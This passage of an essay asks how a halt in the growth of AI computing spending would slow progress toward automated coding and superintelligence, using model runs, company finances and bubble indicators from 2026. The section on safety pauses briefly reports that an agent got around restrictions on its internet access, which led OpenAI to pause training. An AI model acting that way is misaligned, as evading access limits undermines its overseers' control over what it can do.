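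If *ε* falls as computing power grows, the delays are longer still. The Llama and Qwen results are weak evidence that it does. When Whitfill and his co-authors allowed for this fall, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability rose from two years to seven.

The forecast's dates are now outdated. OpenAI has reportedly enlarged its computing plans since the forecast, which would delay the slowdown. The time horizon has also grown faster than the forecast assumed. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is about 3.4 doublings longer. At four months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Even at the older rate of 196 days per doubling, they would reach it in early 2028.

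This acceleration also conflicts with the model if growth in total computing power did not speed up after 2024 as well, because the two growth rates were then not proportional. One explanation is that companies found a better use for their computers in training reasoning models. A single improvement of that kind could raise the time horizon quickly for a while without changing its long-run relationship with computing power. The acceleration could also mean that good ideas depend less on computing power than the model assumes.

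If the proportional rule is roughly right, progress would slow severely when spending stopped growing, even if no company cut its budget. Computing power would then increase by about 35 percent a year from falling prices, instead of more than fourfold. On a logarithmic scale that is about a fifth of the normal speed, so a doubling time of four months would become about 19 months.

### What happens if growth stops

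The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model of the same question. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a version that forecasts an "automated coder", which fully automates coding, and later superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A member of the project ran the model with Kokotajlo's assumptions and then stopped the growth of computing power for training and experiments at two times.

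| Growth of computing power | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping growth in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, but stopping in 2029 delays it by only one. This is partly because less work remains at the start of 2029, 1.2 years of normal progress compared with about three at the start of 2027. Progress also slows less after the later stop. The 1.2 years of work take 2.2 years, slightly over half the normal speed, while the three years of work take about 12, a quarter of the normal speed.

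The speed is higher because companies keep the computers they already own. When growth stops, researchers can still run as many experiments each month as before. They lose only the machines that would have been added later, and that loss is small in the first year and large by the tenth. A company whose computing power stops growing in 2029 also has four to nine times as much of it for experiments as it had two years earlier, because the amount doubled or tripled each year.

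A rough calculation reproduces the fourfold slowdown after a stop in 2027. The project estimates that ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as many programmers make it only about twice as productive. Given how fast companies have been adding both, computing power accounts for around 70 percent of the growth in research effort. Without more computing power, improvement in algorithms slows gradually and averages about half its normal speed over the following 12 years. Algorithms account for roughly half of AI progress, and the other half, which comes from larger training runs, stops, so overall progress averages about a quarter of its normal speed.

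Unlike the history of AI winters, these figures give an estimate of the winter rate, the speed of progress during a winter as a share of its normal speed. If computing power stopped growing for six years from 2027 and progress ran at a quarter of its normal speed throughout, the delay would be 4.5 years. In the model, progress is faster than that at first, so the delay would be somewhat shorter. The equation that Whitfill and his co-authors used gives a lower long-run speed, about a tenth of normal, because it gives less weight to researchers.

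Both models depend on guesses about how much computing power contributes to research. The AI Futures Project got its estimate partly by asking AI researchers, who have never worked for a decade on a fixed set of machines. Researchers who can run fewer experiments might learn to choose them better. The earlier winters give some reason to expect this, since Jelinek's group at IBM and the neural network researchers did important work on computers that would now seem very weak.

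Losing existing machines would slow progress more than an end to growth in computing power would. In another analysis with the AI Futures model, a company loses nine tenths of its research computing power and stays at that level. Progress from one milestone to the next then takes about six times as long as it would if computing power had only stopped growing, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. A law or an international agreement could impose a cut of that size. A financial crash probably wouldn't cause one across the industry, because the chips would still exist and their owners would want to earn money from them.

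Individual companies could still lose access to computing power. An AI developer that can't pay for its rented computers has to give them up. It can also cut research spending much faster than a data centre's owner can recover the cost of the building. But falling demand would make rented computing cheaper, so research groups with some money left could run more experiments per dollar than before the crash, at least for the few years that the chips last.

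### Whether AI could make up for missing computers

Both calculations may exaggerate the delay if AI itself does more of the research. Millions of copies of a capable model could write code, design experiments and look for better algorithms. In principle, progress could then continue or accelerate on a fixed number of computers. People call an extreme version of this a "software-only singularity". Whitfill and his co-authors exclude it by assumption because their main equation has no term for researchers. Their results are therefore not evidence against it.

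Some evidence from 2026 supports this possibility. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to its code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI's agents have become much better at research tasks lasting several hours. In an October assessment, METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because the company was using AI.

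But this acceleration happened while computing power was growing very fast. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, to more than four times its level a year earlier. Part of that spending served customers rather than research, but the company was not short of computers. Its experience shows that AI can speed up research when computers are plentiful, but nobody has observed how much AI researchers achieve when a company cannot buy more.

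AI researchers may also contribute less when the supply of computers stops growing. They need computers to run on, so a company with a fixed supply has to divide it among AI researchers, experiments and training runs. Writing code faster does not help much if the code then waits in a queue. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hundredfold increase in programming labour only doubles research effort. On that estimate, programming labour would have to grow about ninefold every year to replace what new computers usually contribute to research. In the project's model, even unlimited programming labour can multiply research effort by at most 15. At the normal rate of growth, research effort would reach that limit in about eight years, and the extra labour would not make training runs larger.

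Those estimates apply only to programming. An AI that also chose better experiments could waste less computing power, which might matter far more than writing code quickly. Even then, some research must be done in sequence. If a training run takes three months and the next one depends on its results, adding researchers won't let the next one start sooner. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that such limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated AI research.

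The strength of this objection depends on when the winter starts. If it started in 2027, AI would have to make up for the missing computers while people still directed most of its research. By 2029, AI may need much less direction. AI research assistants therefore add to the advantage of a late winter over an early one.

### How the companies were paying for computers in late 2026

By the simplest measure, investment, there was no sign of a winter in late 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their combined plans for the year rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its own figure by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record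 ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America expects the largest data centre companies to invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027.

The source of the money has changed, though. Until recently the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of profits. The table below gives their third-quarter free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. It uses Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, and takes the capital spending for Alphabet, Google's parent company, from Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

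| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over in the same quarter. They now need outside money to cover the shortfall. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta $95 billion. Together with Microsoft and Oracle, the three companies also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. These companies remain very profitable, so they could go back to spending only what they earn, but they would have to build less.

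AI developers depend even more on future growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, after rising over 140 percent in the second. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company also returned to an operating loss, of $567 million, or about 3 percent of revenue. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives a much larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but much of that reflects changes in the estimated value of financial contracts, not money spent.

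Anthropic's obligations are a better indication of the risk. It has promised to pay about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can easily meet these commitments if revenue keeps growing by half every few months, but if growth stops, it can't, and the companies building data centres for it would lose one of their largest customers.

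### Signs of a bubble

Investors became nervous in the autumn. The four large technology companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing their third-quarter results. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, declared that the AI gold rush "as we knew it" was over. Borrowing had also become more expensive. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, and long-term government bond yields reached levels last seen in 2002, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026).

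Investors still provided money. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, during a seven-week period in which the chipmaker NVIDIA lost 46 percent of its market value. Two days before the sale, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Even at the top price, and with all the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, that would have raised about $74 billion. The company must have increased the price or the number of shares after that filing, which suggests that demand was strong.

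Customers were also using what the companies built. Google's quarterly cloud revenue doubled over the year to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's rose by 39 percent to $46 billion. Google reported more demand for its data centres than it could meet. In the expert systems boom, by contrast, the products disappointed their buyers.

However, investors can lose heavily on a technology that works well. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes a "profitability bust", in which the economy benefits from AI but competition prevents AI suppliers from earning enough to repay their investment. It also describes how American railway companies borrowed heavily to build new lines in the nineteenth century. When they offered more bonds than investors wanted to buy, many went bankrupt, and the financial panic of 1873 followed. The railways continued to carry passengers and goods. Such a crash in AI might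 not fully meet the definition of a winter, since interest in AI could remain high, but it would slow the growth of computing power as much as a winter would.

The longer record of AI investment is more reassuring. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, presents a database of 914 AI companies and 1,742 funding rounds and valuations. Funding for particular kinds of AI has repeatedly collapsed, falling by 86 percent in two years for office automation and by 67 percent for computer vision. But total private investment in AI never stayed below half its previous level for long, because investors moved their money to other kinds of AI. Other firms absorbed between 60 and 80 percent of failed AI companies and kept some of their engineers and technology.

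The same study shows why this pattern may not continue. Investors could move from computer vision to self-driving cars because each was a small part of the field. In 2026, AI accounted for 83 percent of US venture capital, and two companies made up about half the value of AI start-ups. If language models disappointed investors, no other kind of AI would be large enough to absorb the money. Much of the funding also now comes from the balance sheets of large companies and from debt. Unlike venture capitalists, who can wait many years for a start-up to succeed, lenders expect payment on a fixed date.

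Grunewald's estimate of a 5 percent chance of a winter by 2030 rested mainly on how useful AI systems already were. The finances of 2026 weaken that reasoning because they show that companies can sell useful products and still depend on outside money. The historical rate of 3 to 5 percent a year probably also understates the risk in the next few years, since it averages over long periods when funding was too low to collapse. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that computing power can keep growing at its present rate until 2030, but it lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why it might not. The chance of a substantial fall in spending before 2030 therefore seems considerably higher than 5 percent, though this evidence does not support a precise figure.

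A fall that met Grunewald's test would still leave companies buying many chips. Half of the spending planned for 2026 is about $365 billion, well above the roughly $250 billion that the four large companies spent in 2024. Suppose chip purchases have been doubling every year, so that half of all the chips in use are less than a year old. If purchases then fell by half, the next year's chips would increase the total by 25 percent instead of doubling it. By the proportional rule, the time horizon would grow at about a third of its normal speed that year. Progress would slow further if purchases stayed at the lower level, because each year's chips would add a smaller share to the total and old chips would wear out.

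Such a crash would also take time to affect computing power, because data centres now under construction would continue to open during 2027. In the more severe of the two AI Futures runs, computing power stops growing at the start of 2027, which is unlikely. A crash that year would more plausibly slow growth from 2028 onwards, which falls between the two dates that the project tested.

### The safety pauses of 2026

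In 2026, AI companies paused some of their own training because their models had become dangerous to test, whereas earlier winters came when sponsors decided that AI was not capable enough. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August, and paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

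During these pauses, researchers stopped some training while companies bought computers at a record rate. In a funding winter, by contrast, researchers can continue to train models on the computers they have, but few new ones arrive. A complete stop of two weeks delays progress by at most two weeks, and probably by less, because researchers can analyse old results in the meantime and have more computers when they resume.

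A long pause could still lead to a winter. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down and other executives agreed, AI and chip shares fell around the world. Chip shares recovered within about a week, helped by the success of Meta's new AI assistant. If companies had stopped releasing better models for a year or two, their revenue might have grown too slowly to pay for the data centres they had already ordered, and lenders would have had good reason to stop financing new ones.
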